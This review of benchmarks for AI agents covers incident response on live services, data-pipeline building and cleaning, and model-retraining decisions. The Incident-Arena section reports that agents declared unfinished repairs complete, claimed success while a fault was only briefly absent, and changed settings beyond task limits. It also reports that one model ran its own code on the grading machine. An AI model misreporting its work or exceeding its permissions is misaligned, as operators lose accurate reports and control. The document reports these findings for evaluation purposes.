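Without background faults, Claude Code diagnosed 72.6% of cases correctly and repaired 83.6% of those. It also repaired 54.1% of the cases it misdiagnosed, so its overall repair rate works out to 75.5%, and about a fifth of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. The same calculation gives 30% for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. Sometimes the agents matched a symptom to a familiar remedy that happened to work. At other times they saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. Stratus can undo a failed attempt before making the next one.

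Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, and the agents did much worse on them. Without background faults, Claude Code got both diagnosis and repair right in 60.8% of attempts at the 34 problems taken from earlier benchmarks and in 28.2% of attempts at the 13 new ones. On the new problems, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell to 17.9% and Codex to 15.4%. The samples are small, and Claude Code's score on the new problems rose to 48.7% when background faults were added, probably by chance.

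In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally fails to return data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk. Other problems involve metastable failures, in which a brief shock leaves a system stuck in a bad state. One application waits only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retries up to 30 times. When a short processor overload delays replies, every request times out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shock has passed. The agents usually found the cause within the application but missed the lack of capacity that it interacted with, and none identified both.

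Clark and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that create faults with chaos-engineering tools, which disrupt a running system from outside, for instance by dropping its network traffic. Such a tool produces symptoms without a defect, so the only real fix is to switch the tool off. Qi and colleagues used one of these tools, so their list of valid repairs must partly reflect their judgment of what would fix a similar but genuine fault.

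### SRE-Marathon: about 60 overlapping faults

In SREGym, an agent knows that something is wrong and has only one incident to deal with. On-call engineers often have neither advantage, so *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) puts agents in charge of an application for a whole shift.

In each run, the benchmark injects about 60 faults over an hour, at an increasing rate, then continues for half an hour without adding more. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it. On average, about six are active at once, with peaks of ten or eleven. The faults come from a catalogue of 700 and include wrong settings, direct disruptions such as an exhausted processor, and code changes that pass their tests but contain a defect. The mix of fault types is based on a study of severe incidents at one large cloud service.

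Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. The benchmark starts the agent every 120 seconds, gives it the full history of alerts and its own earlier notes, and stops each run after 110 seconds. Its 19 tools let the agent read telemetry and source code, report incidents, restart or roll back a service, change a setting, or write and release a code fix. The test covered three applications, with 11, 20 and 41 services.

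#### How the score works

The benchmark gives each fault f up to three points of credit. Let a_f be 1 if the agent has grouped at least one of the fault's alerts into an incident that matches the fault, and 0 otherwise. Let b_f be 1 if the agent names exactly the right service and the right faulty item within it, such as a setting or a program version. Let c_f be 1 if the agent's action repairs the fault before the benchmark removes it. With N faults, the score is:

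Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/N) × Σ (a_f + a_f·b_f + a_f·b_f·c_f) / 3

Here d is 1 if the agent ever attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected secret, and 0 otherwise. No agent attempted a forbidden operation in these tests.

Because of the multiplication, an agent gets credit for a diagnosis only if it has grouped the alerts correctly, and for a repair only if both the grouping and the diagnosis are correct. An agent that groups every alert correctly but never names a cause or repairs a fault gets (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 for each fault, for an overall score of 33.3. If it also named every cause, it would score 66.7 without repairing anything.

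#### Results

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods. One used no language model, and they ran the other nine with each of two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, making 19 entries. The table shows nine of these entries, with results averaged over the three applications.

| Method | Model | Faults grouped | Faults located | Faults repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
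| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| COCA | GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% | 28.0 |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.6 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |
| OpenSRE | Kimi K2.5 | 9.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 3.7 |

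The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, once with Kimi K2.5 and twice with GPT-5.6 Luna. ORBIT ranked sixth on its grouping alone, without ever changing the system.

The runbook is a table that links each alert to one scripted action, such as a rollback when errors rise or a restart when a service crashes. It scored 33.5, higher than 17 of the 18 entries that used a language model, and had the highest repair rate. The people who wrote it also wrote the benchmark's 44 alert rules, which gave it an advantage. It still repaired faults poorly. Only four of its 179 actions reached a fault that was later repaired, and customers got 11% more failed or slow requests than in a run where nobody intervened.

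Keep-agent, the best-performing system, is closer to a workflow than an agent because its language model doesn't choose the steps. It groups alerts by fixed rules, calls the model once per interval to identify causes and plan repairs, and has a program carry out the plan. At this fault rate, that fixed structure helped more than letting the model choose every tool call, as ReAct does. ReAct scored 25.4 with Kimi K2.5 and 16.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

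Most methods that acted chose the right service but the wrong remedy. With Kimi K2.5, for example, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted faults that it never repaired. As faults accumulated, agents mainly wrote more reports. ReAct's incident reports per call rose from 3.9 to 35.5, while its data reads rose only from 8.9 to 13.8.

Some repairs would have worked if the agents had made them sooner. In one run, a release had the wrong version label and needed to be rolled back. Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the benchmark's policy check rejected. It rolled the service back at minute 52, but the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect. Keep-agent encountered the same type of fault in another application and rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began. The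 service had recovered five minutes later, with two minutes to spare.

Tian and colleagues also compared the failed and slow requests in each run with those in a run without any intervention. The results ranged from 77.4% to 150.5% of that baseline, so some agents seem to have made matters much worse. ORBIT changed nothing, so its two entries should have been 100%, but they were 92.8% and 98.6%. Differences of several points between methods may therefore be due to chance.

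### Objections to the SRE-Marathon results

Neither model was among the strongest available. Tian and colleagues chose cheaper ones and kept each run under $8 because companies process large numbers of alerts every day. Stronger models would probably do better, but the choice of model cannot explain most of the failure, since Kimi K2.5 repaired about 40% of SREGym's problems while no method using it repaired more than 2.3% of faults in SRE-Marathon.

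The time limits probably matter more. On SREGym, the fastest combination, Codex with GPT-5.4, averaged 376 seconds per repair, and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 averaged more than 1,200. In SRE-Marathon, a fault lasted between 240 and 720 seconds, and the agent had to work on it in sessions of 110 seconds while handling several others. Many of the faults would have ended before agents working at SREGym's pace could fix them.

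The fault rate was also deliberately extreme. In lighter runs with five faults that stayed active until the end, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of them. It repaired 18.3% with ten faults and 0.6% in the full runs. These runs also differed in how long faults lasted, the interval between calls and the random seed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of load. It does suggest that the 2.4% ceiling applies when many faults occur at once, not in ordinary operation.

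ReAct's score changed much less than its repair rate. It scored 38.9% in the five-fault runs and 25.4% in the full runs. In the five-fault runs, it grouped 80% of faults and repaired 50%, but it located only 20% and so earned repair credit for just 16.7%. The score is the average of the grouping, location and credited repair rates, (0.80 + 0.20 + 0.167) / 3 = 38.9%. An agent can therefore earn a third of the marks by grouping faults without fixing any, but it gets no repair credit for fixing a fault without locating it. A company deciding whether to let an agent act should look at the repair rate and the effect on customers before the overall score.

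The ranking of methods with similar scores is also uncertain. ReAct scored 7.3, 17.0 and 20.1 on the same application under three random schedules of faults.

### Incident-Arena: stronger models with more time

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models in October 2026 and gave them an hour for each incident. Its 20 tasks use two real business applications, Saleor and ERPNext, and a workplace chat system modelled on Slack. Each task contains one to three faults. The 3,000 trials cover ten models and several levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task.

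The marking is stricter than SREGym's. After the agent finishes, a program sends traffic to the application for another three minutes and checks speed, errors and completed requests. It then checks that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, that the data are intact and that the agent changed only what the task permitted. A trial passes only if all these checks succeed.

The table gives pass@1 and an estimate of pass^5 (five passes in a row), pooled over all levels of reasoning effort.

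| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 9.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 4.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 5.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 3.9% |

The results are uncertain because there are only 20 tasks, 13 of them on the chat system. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the best single setting, from 60% to 65%, and some of its task-by-task results disagree. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is large enough to trust despite these problems, but the order of neighbouring models may be wrong.

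#### Why correct fixes failed

Agents usually made progress quickly, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials the agent made every change in the reference solution, yet only 59% of those trials passed. Two causes each accounted for about half of the failures.

In 340 trials the service had not recovered. Some agents reported success while a queue was still draining or a restart was unfinished. More often, the fix did not clear damage the fault had left, such as duplicate records. In another 329 trials the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept making changes after the correct fix. Some agents, for example, moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time or raised the number of database connections above the permitted limit.

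Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly have trouble stopping at the right point. After applying the full fix, agents that made no further changes passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that made more. This comparison probably overstates the harm of extra changes, because agents are more likely to continue when they detect that the service hasn't recovered. The evidence on partial fixes is clearer. In tasks with several faults, agents fixed only some of the faults in 595 trials, and declared the repair complete in 549 of those trials.

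In a separate experiment, the team altered one task so that an outside process reintroduced the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent tested the database while the fault was briefly absent and reported that it had solved the problem. Watching recovery measurements for a set period, as the repair loop does, would guard against this mistake.

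More reasoning effort helped little. Among the eight models with five reasoning effort levels, the pass rate was 39.2% at the lowest level and 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. The average cost per attempt rose from $1.46 to $3.38.

Agents also exceeded their instructions. In 448 failures, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. During development of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded the answers. Fu and colleagues attribute this to their own mistake of leaving out the requirements for submitting an answer.

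The paper reports no results for human engineers on these tasks, so it's unclear how far 59% is below expert performance. The only human comparison it cites comes from DBA-Bench, a separate benchmark that covers live databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its cases, and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

### Diagnosis without repair

A company can avoid the risks of automated repair by letting an agent read telemetry but change nothing. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* tests something closer to this read-only use. Agents receive a recorded snapshot of an incident and must name all the components responsible for it, losing marks for any others they name. Of the models that Artificial Analysis (2026) tested at the launch in May, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 47%. On a later version of the leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, followed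 by Step 5 Preview (55.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.5%).

Longer investigations did not necessarily produce better answers. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns per task on average and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored about 46%.

GPT-6 Astra also appears on the later leaderboard, but outside the top three. On Incident-Arena, it passed 59.0% of trials, compared with 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reversal is only suggestive because the two benchmarks use different systems and scoring, but it fits other evidence that a model's skill at diagnosis is a poor predictor of its skill at repair.

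#### Healthy systems

Every task in SREGym and Incident-Arena contains a fault. Live systems are healthy most of the time, so an agent that monitors one must be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. ORCA-bench, which Gong and colleagues released in July 2026, tests this with recorded telemetry, using 884 tasks with an incident and 195 without one. The tasks also vary in how specific the initial report is, when someone notices the problem and whether other faults occur at the same time. According to Fu and colleagues, the weakest model on the benchmark invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

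Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, found similar errors in a small study from May 2026. They work for a company that sells a tool meant to prevent such errors, and they asked each agent only three questions about a healthy system. Codex with GPT-5.4 mini and HolmesGPT with Claude Sonnet each reported a non-existent incident in two of the three answers. Codex based one of these reports on errors left over from a restart 74 minutes earlier. HolmesGPT concluded that the checkout service was not responding, but its own connection test had failed because a program was missing.

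Claude Code reported no false incidents, but it took an average of 348 seconds and 909,000 tokens to answer each question about the healthy system, about seven times as many tokens as when there was a real fault. If this holds more generally, an agent that inspects a system on a schedule will use the most tokens when nothing is wrong.

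## Agents that build data pipelines and clean data

Companies use agents to build pipelines that collect records from several sources and turn them into tables for models and reports, and to find and correct wrong values in those tables. A company can load and report wrong data for months before anyone realises, whereas customers notice when a service goes down. A team can test a new pipeline against a known answer, but corrections are harder to check because often nobody has recorded the true value.

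### Building a pipeline

Many pipelines extract data, load it unchanged into a data warehouse (a central database for analysis) and transform it there. For the late-payment model, the pipeline would copy invoices from the accounting software and payments from the bank into the warehouse, then match payments to invoices and calculate each customer's average delay.

ELT-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, has 100 tasks in building data pipelines. The agent receives connection details, the layout of the source tables and a short description of each column it must produce. It configures the connections, runs the loading jobs and writes SQL queries to build the target tables. Each of the 203 target tables passes only if every column matches the reference answer.

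In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (March 2026), Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues reran the benchmark with the same agent framework and a newer model. They then corrected errors in the benchmark and graded the agent again.

| Model and grading | Extraction and loading | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, original grading | 37% of tasks | 1% of tables (2 of 203) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original grading | 96% of tasks | 22.66% of tables (46 of 203) |
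| Claude Sonnet 4.5, corrected grading | 96% of tasks | 32.51% of tables (66 of 203) |

The newer model nearly solved extraction and loading, at least for the source types in the benchmark. The transformation score still looked suspiciously low, because systems that turn a single question into SQL exceed 81% on a related test, so the team examined the grading.

#### The audit of 660 columns

In 81 tasks, the agent produced target tables that failed the comparison, and these tables had 660 mismatched columns in total. For each column, a second agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, looked for a query that would reproduce the reference answer exactly, and it found one for 630 of them. A data engineer then read all the reports and decided whether the tested agent or the benchmark was at fault.

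The agent was at fault in 442 cases and the benchmark in 218. The benchmark's errors were of three kinds:

- In 156 cases, the grading script rejected an answer equivalent to the reference. For one country's growth rate, the agent gave 0.0441 and the reference had 4.41, meaning 4.41%.
- In 32 cases, the column description was ambiguous. One asked for matches won in "the 2010 season", but football seasons span two calendar years.
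- In 30 cases, the reference answer itself was unreliable. One column should have marked posts by the most influential user, but the reference marked posts by two users who ranked around 306th by reputation.

Zanoli and colleagues changed the script to accept equivalent formats and removed the 30 unreliable columns. They kept the ambiguous descriptions because agents will also receive unclear requests at work. The corrections added 20 passing tables, compared with 44 from changing the model.

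A low benchmark score is therefore a reason to read some of the failed answers before concluding that agents cannot do the job. But two-thirds of the tables still failed after the corrections, and most of the agent's errors were real SQL mistakes. Faulty logic and wrongly joined tables accounted for 378 of the 442. For example, a query that joins customers to payments can drop every customer who has not yet paid, which would ruin a late-payment model without raising an error message.

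The pass rate is also a poor measure of how much of the work was right, because a single wrong column fails the whole table and target tables average about twelve columns. Roughly four-fifths of the agent's columns were correct.

The audit covered only mismatched columns, so it could raise the score but not lower it. This bias seems small, since engineers who checked a sample of 15 accepted columns agreed with the grading every time.

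An agent can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request. *kRAIG* (Siva, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Cisco that does this before it writes a pipeline. On eight ELT-Bench tasks, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 75% on loading and 25% on transformation. The best alternative scored 75% and 12.5%, but eight tasks are too few to establish a difference.

#### Newer models

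Zanoli and colleagues tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) tested 16 models on 100 tasks reconstructed from production code. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 74.9 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 74.3. The lowest score was 60.3.

These scores are not comparable with the 32.51% on ELT-Bench-Verified, because DataClawEval gives partial credit. In most tasks, 70% of the score depends on the output and 30% on how the agent worked, including whether it inspected the data first and checked its results afterwards.

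The models did not solve the same tasks consistently across repeated runs. The team ran four models three times each. The least stable, Hy3, solved 75.5% of tasks at least once but only 49.0% all three times. The gap was about eight percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most stable.

The researchers also had two language models grade Opus 4.8's work without running it. The models gave it 82.1 and 84.4, while programs that checked the output gave it 74.3. A company that uses one agent to approve another's pipeline may therefore get too favourable a verdict unless it also runs the pipeline and checks the result.

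### Pipelines that work once and fail later

Running a pipeline once also doesn't show that it will work in a live system, where records can arrive late, twice or out of order, and a job can crash halfway and restart. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, October 2026) tested how pipelines written by agents handle these conditions.

In each of the 40 tasks, the agent must build a pipeline that updates a stored table whenever a new batch arrives. The agent has up to three turns to pass an ordinary test on fixed data. The benchmark then runs the finished pipeline on the same records under harder delivery schedules. The final table should always equal one calculated from the complete set of records. A failure is silent if the table differs and the pipeline reports no error.

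The table shows six of the eleven models. The right-hand column covers only pipelines that passed the ordinary test.

| Model | Passed the ordinary test | Later failed silently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% |

Most of these models score about the same on the ordinary test, but their silent failure rates differ greatly. The gap between the top two could be due to chance.

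One faulty pipeline compared each arriving sale with the stored history but not with the other sales in its batch. When a batch contained the same sale twice, the pipeline stored both copies and reported revenue of 675 instead of 425, an overstatement of 59%. The agent had followed its instructions closely. In the prompt for that run, Kothari told it to insert a sale only if it was "not already present" and did not mention duplicates that arrive together.

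A one-paragraph warning about late, repeated and out-of-order data helped the strongest models most. Silent failures fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, although with 40 tasks the true rate could still be as high as 7.5%. For Sonnet 5, the warning cut silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5% but raised crashes from 9.0% to 37.0%. Total failures therefore fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. This still helps because crashes are easier to notice.

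People make such mistakes too. Four data engineers attempted five of the tasks, and 57.1% of their pipelines that passed the ordinary test later failed silently. The comparison is rough because the engineers were unpaid volunteers and produced only 19 pipelines. Kothari designed the tasks to expose timing problems, so the failure rates do not estimate how often production pipelines fail.

### Measuring repairs to data

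A pipeline can handle every delivery correctly and still pass on wrong values from its sources. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, define a data error as a cell whose value differs from the truth. They distinguish outliers, missing values, broken rules (such as two customers with the same identifier) and broken patterns (such as a date in the wrong format).

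Researchers measure data cleaning by comparing each cell with a table of true values. In this invented example, all the other cells are correct, and the agent leaves them unchanged.

| Cell | Recorded value | True value | After cleaning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 1, customer | Nortwind Ltd | Northwind Ltd | Northwind Ltd | Correct repair |
| Invoice 2, due date | 31/05/26 | 2026-05-31 | 2026-05-31 | Correct repair |
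| Invoice 3, amount | 45,000 | 4,500 | 450 | Wrong repair |
| Invoice 4, payment terms | Blank | 30 days | Blank | Missed error |
| Invoice 5, currency | USD | EUR | USD | Missed error |
| Invoice 6, amount | 98,000 | 98,000 | 9,800 | Damaged value |

Precision is the share of the agent's changes that were correct, and recall is the share of errors that it repaired correctly. The agent changed four cells, two of them correctly, and the table began with five errors:

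Precision = 2 / 4 = 50%

Recall = 2 / 5 = 40%

F1 combines the two into a single score, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 44%

*Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates precision this way. Other researchers count only damage to correct cells against precision and treat a wrong repair as an error that the agent missed. By that method, the same agent has a precision of 2/3 (67%) and an F1 of 50%.

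All three measures give every cell equal weight. Correcting a misspelled name raises the score as much as corrupting the 98,000 invoice lowers it, even if that invoice is the largest of the year.

### Editing values or writing a program

An agent can clean a table by reading the rows and replacing values directly. It then has to call the model again for each new batch, and reviewers have only a list of changes to check. Alternatively, the agent can write a cleaning program that people can inspect, test on a copy of the data and rerun without a model.

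*TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, June 2026) takes the second approach. A person first corrects a sample of rows, 110 to 369 in the tests, which takes an hour or two. Agents look for recurring kinds of error in the sample, plan repairs and write Python code. An ordinary program runs the code on the sample, counts the correct and incorrect changes, and returns the results to the agents for another attempt. It then applies the best version of the code to the whole table. The stages run in a fixed order, so the system is closer to a workflow than to a free-running agent.

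Each repair has a guard, a condition that a value must meet before the program may change it. In a table of tax records, the program turns 7.0 into 7 but leaves 1.95 alone, because the guard requires every digit after the decimal point to be zero. If a repair needs outside knowledge, as with an ambiguous address, the agents must leave the value unchanged.

The table compares TabClean on six public datasets with IterClean, which has a language model edit values directly.

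| Dataset | Rows | TabClean precision | TabClean recall | TabClean F1 | IterClean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Flight | 2,376 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Beers | 2,410 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Tax | 200,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Rayyan (medical articles) | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Movies | 7,390 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

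On large tables, TabClean's approach of writing a cleaning program is cheaper than IterClean. The program for the tax table cost $0.08 in model calls to write, and the whole process took 4.42 minutes. One IterClean pass through the same table cost $93.49, and another pass would mean paying again. On the small Rayyan table, TabClean cost more, at $1.66 against $0.85 for IterClean.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a program, because TabClean also used stronger models for planning and coding. It had far more labelled data than IterClean, too, which needs only five corrected rows. When TabClean's sample was a random 1% of rows, its F1 on the hospital data fell from 0.87 to 0.13. Its near-perfect precision was calculated with the more lenient method, and shows that TabClean rarely damaged a correct value, not that its repairs were nearly always right.

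The tax program also strips leading zeros from US postal codes, turning 00627 into 627. Real postal codes need those zeros, but the benchmark's "clean" reference table lacks them, so the benchmark counts the damage as a correct repair. An engineer could spot the mistake by reading a few lines of the program much more easily than by checking a list of more than 100,000 edited values.

The Rayyan result has a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues found that 94% of TabClean's credited repairs on their version of the table only reproduced a date conversion in the reference data. In another Rayyan test, a repair that matched the journal number in PubMed, the medical literature database, earned no credit because a spreadsheet had altered the number in the reference data.

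TabClean also tested reuse only on other rows of the same tables. It acknowledges that column meanings and formats change over time, and that long-running pipelines would need stronger checks before reusing an old program.

### Repairs from memory

Another drawback of public test tables is that they contain famous hospitals and films that a model may have seen in training. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters by copying the tables and replacing the real names with invented ones, while keeping the errors in the same cells. They then asked eight language models to repair both versions.

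Some film records had a range of years where a single year belonged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year 91% of the time when the films had their real names, but only 18% of the time when those were replaced with invented names made from English words, although the table still contained the same candidate years. A company's own records are more like the renamed tables, since a model is unlikely to have read about a small firm's customers. Scores on public data may therefore overstate how well direct editing would work on company records.

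TabClean depends less on such knowledge. Its scores stayed high on the renamed hospital and beer tables, where it could still use repeated records and regular formats.

A model's prior knowledge can also lead it to replace correct values. In another test, the team assigned new directors to well-known films and treated those entries as correct. Under a standard prompt, commercial models changed 68% to 100% of them back to the real directors. When told to rely on evidence in the table, they changed 0% to 40%. In a customer database, the equivalent mistake would be replacing a company's new address with a better-known old one.

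### Why cleaning errors stay silent

Suppose a table shows that a customer took 95 days to pay an invoice, after always paying within 35. Someone may have mistyped the payment date, or the customer may be running out of money, and the number alone doesn't show which. If an agent changes 95 to 35, every job still succeeds, and a check for unusual values now passes. A model that predicts late payments may then learn from the altered record when the company retrains it.

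Liu and colleagues make the same point about unusually large transactions, which may be input errors or real anomalies. Statistical checks can confuse the two. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) used a predictive model to look for errors in 232 scientific measurements collected from research papers. The model flagged 20, and about half of those were legitimate. The paper recommends using such flags to decide which values a person should check, not which to delete.

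In a separate test on error-free data, the check still flagged 4.5% of records, and deleting them made a prediction model slightly less accurate. When 15% of the records contained errors, giving suspicious records less weight worked almost as well as the paper's best cleaning method, without discarding any.

*Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) tested several agent configurations by inserting known errors and unusual but valid values into data. The configuration with the highest rate of safe repairs, 0.770, changed none of the valid values it had flagged as possible problems, but it still made unsafe repairs and unnecessary changes. All 126 final outputs in the study had the required format, so a format check would have accepted every one.

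Mistakes can also build on each other during cleaning. An agent might guess missing payment terms, use them to "correct" a due date, and then use that date to decide whether the customer paid late. By the last step, the guess looks like any other recorded fact. The survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) concludes that cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against accumulating errors and invented repairs. Asking the model to review its own work does not reliably solve this, because the review can introduce new errors.

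Writing a program doesn't remove this risk, because a model that derives its rules from dirty data may treat a common error as the correct pattern. TabClean's corrected sample provides some protection, but only if the corrections are right and the sample includes the relevant kinds of error.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods for estimating uncertainty are mostly heuristic and cannot provide the strict guarantees that data cleaning needs. They call for agents that make conservative decisions, formally validate changes and work within an explicit limit on risk. In the late-payment example, a conservative agent would leave the 95 days in place, flag the record and ask someone to check the payment date against the bank statement.

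## Agents that decide when to retrain and release a model

A model that predicts late payments can get worse when customers change their habits, even if every record it receives is correct. The company has to decide whether to retrain it on newer data and whether the new version is good enough to replace the old one. Companies have automated these decisions much less than they have automated the detection of problems. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, software did most of the monitoring and alerting, but people still did much of the investigation and response.

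### Why drift alone does not justify retraining

A drift detector compares recent data with the data the model learned from, and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount. The difference may not make the model less accurate. For example, if a business wins larger clients who pay as promptly as its old ones, invoice amounts will drift, but a model that relies mainly on payment history may predict as well as before.

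The effect also depends on the model. In Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane's drift test, the altered inputs lowered the prototype's F1 score to 0.495 before it retrained, far below the manually designed pipeline's score.

Some alarms are false. Many teams measure drift with the population stability index (PSI), which sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of the data in each:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

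Here e_i is the share of the training data in bin i, and a_i is the share of the recent data. A common alarm level for PSI is 0.1. With ten equally filled bins and no drift, a batch of 100 invoices exceeds that level by chance about 35% of the time, and a batch of 200 about 2%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles and also found that PSI often gave false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples.

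Statistical tests worked better with small batches in those simulations but still raised a moderate number of false alarms. Running more tests makes false alarms more likely. A team that tests 20 independent features every day at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm a day. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms in the simulations but often caused the tests to miss real drift.

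Even correct drift alarms don't guarantee a better model. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined 29 combinations of data stream, learning algorithm and detector. In 12, more correct alarms went with higher prediction error, and in two with lower error. The other 15 showed no significant relationship. One plausible reason for the higher error is that a model retrained straight after an alarm has few new examples to learn from. The finding is tentative because it changed considerably under a different definition of a correct alarm.

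A fault in the data may also trigger an alarm. If the accounting software starts exporting amounts in cents, every invoice will look a hundred times larger. Retraining on those invoices would teach the model the wrong amounts, so the team should fix the import first.

#### Weighing the cost

Retraining takes computing time and the work of people who prepare the data and check the result, and every release risks introducing a new fault. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put these costs and the cost of wrong predictions into one formula. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one wrong prediction, and N the number of predictions per period. In slightly simplified notation:

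Total cost = eN × (k × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods), where k = c / (eN)

Suppose retraining costs $500, each wrong prediction costs $5, and a business issues 1,000 invoices a month. Then k is 500 / 5,000 = 0.1. If retraining lowers the error rate from 20% to 18%, it prevents 20 errors a month, which saves $100, so it pays for itself after five months. For a business with 50 invoices a month, k is 2 and the same improvement would take 100 months to pay off.

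Regol and colleagues also derived an upper limit of T − √(k / L) on the best number of retrainings over T periods, where L is the most that one more period of data can change the error rate. If L is one percentage point, the larger business should retrain at most eight times in a year. For the smaller one the limit is negative, so it should not retrain at all. The limit is loose, but a team can calculate it before building a detector.

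Drift detectors don't account for these costs. In tests by Regol and colleagues, they did well when retraining was cheap but recommended retraining far too often when it was expensive.

### Schedules, thresholds and learned policies

The simplest alternative to a detector is a fixed schedule, but it can be slow to respond when outcomes arrive late. Suppose customers start paying later on 1 March, and the company retrains its model on the first of each month. With the 37-day wait for outcomes, its complete records on 1 April stop at 23 February, so the April version learns nothing about the change. The May version learns from invoices issued up to 25 March, but most of its training set still reflects the old behaviour.

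Late outcomes can also bias the training data. The company can immediately label an invoice paid after ten days as on time, but it has to wait until day 37 to label one as late. If the company trains on every label it has, nearly all the recent examples will be on-time payments, and the model may learn that customers have become more punctual. The company should leave out every invoice less than 37 days old, including the paid ones.

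The table compares four ways of deciding when to retrain.

| Method | When it retrains | Main weakness when outcomes are late |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | At set intervals | May retrain before outcomes from after the change exist |
| Drift threshold | When inputs or predictions differ enough from the training data | Reacts to harmless drift and can miss a change in how customers pay |
| Performance threshold | When measured error exceeds a limit | Reacts weeks after the model has become worse |
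| Learned policy | When past results suggest that the benefit will exceed the cost | Learns from results that may be out of date |

Teams can combine these signals. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a rule that retrains a model only if there is drift, enough labels are available, and the current model has become worse by a set amount. If there is drift but either of the other conditions fails, the system sends an alert and monitors the model more closely for a set period. It retrains later if enough labels arrive while the drift alarm is still active and the model has become worse. Rollback is a third possible response. In the late-payment example, this rule would trigger an alert in March and probably retraining in April or May, once the company had enough outcomes.

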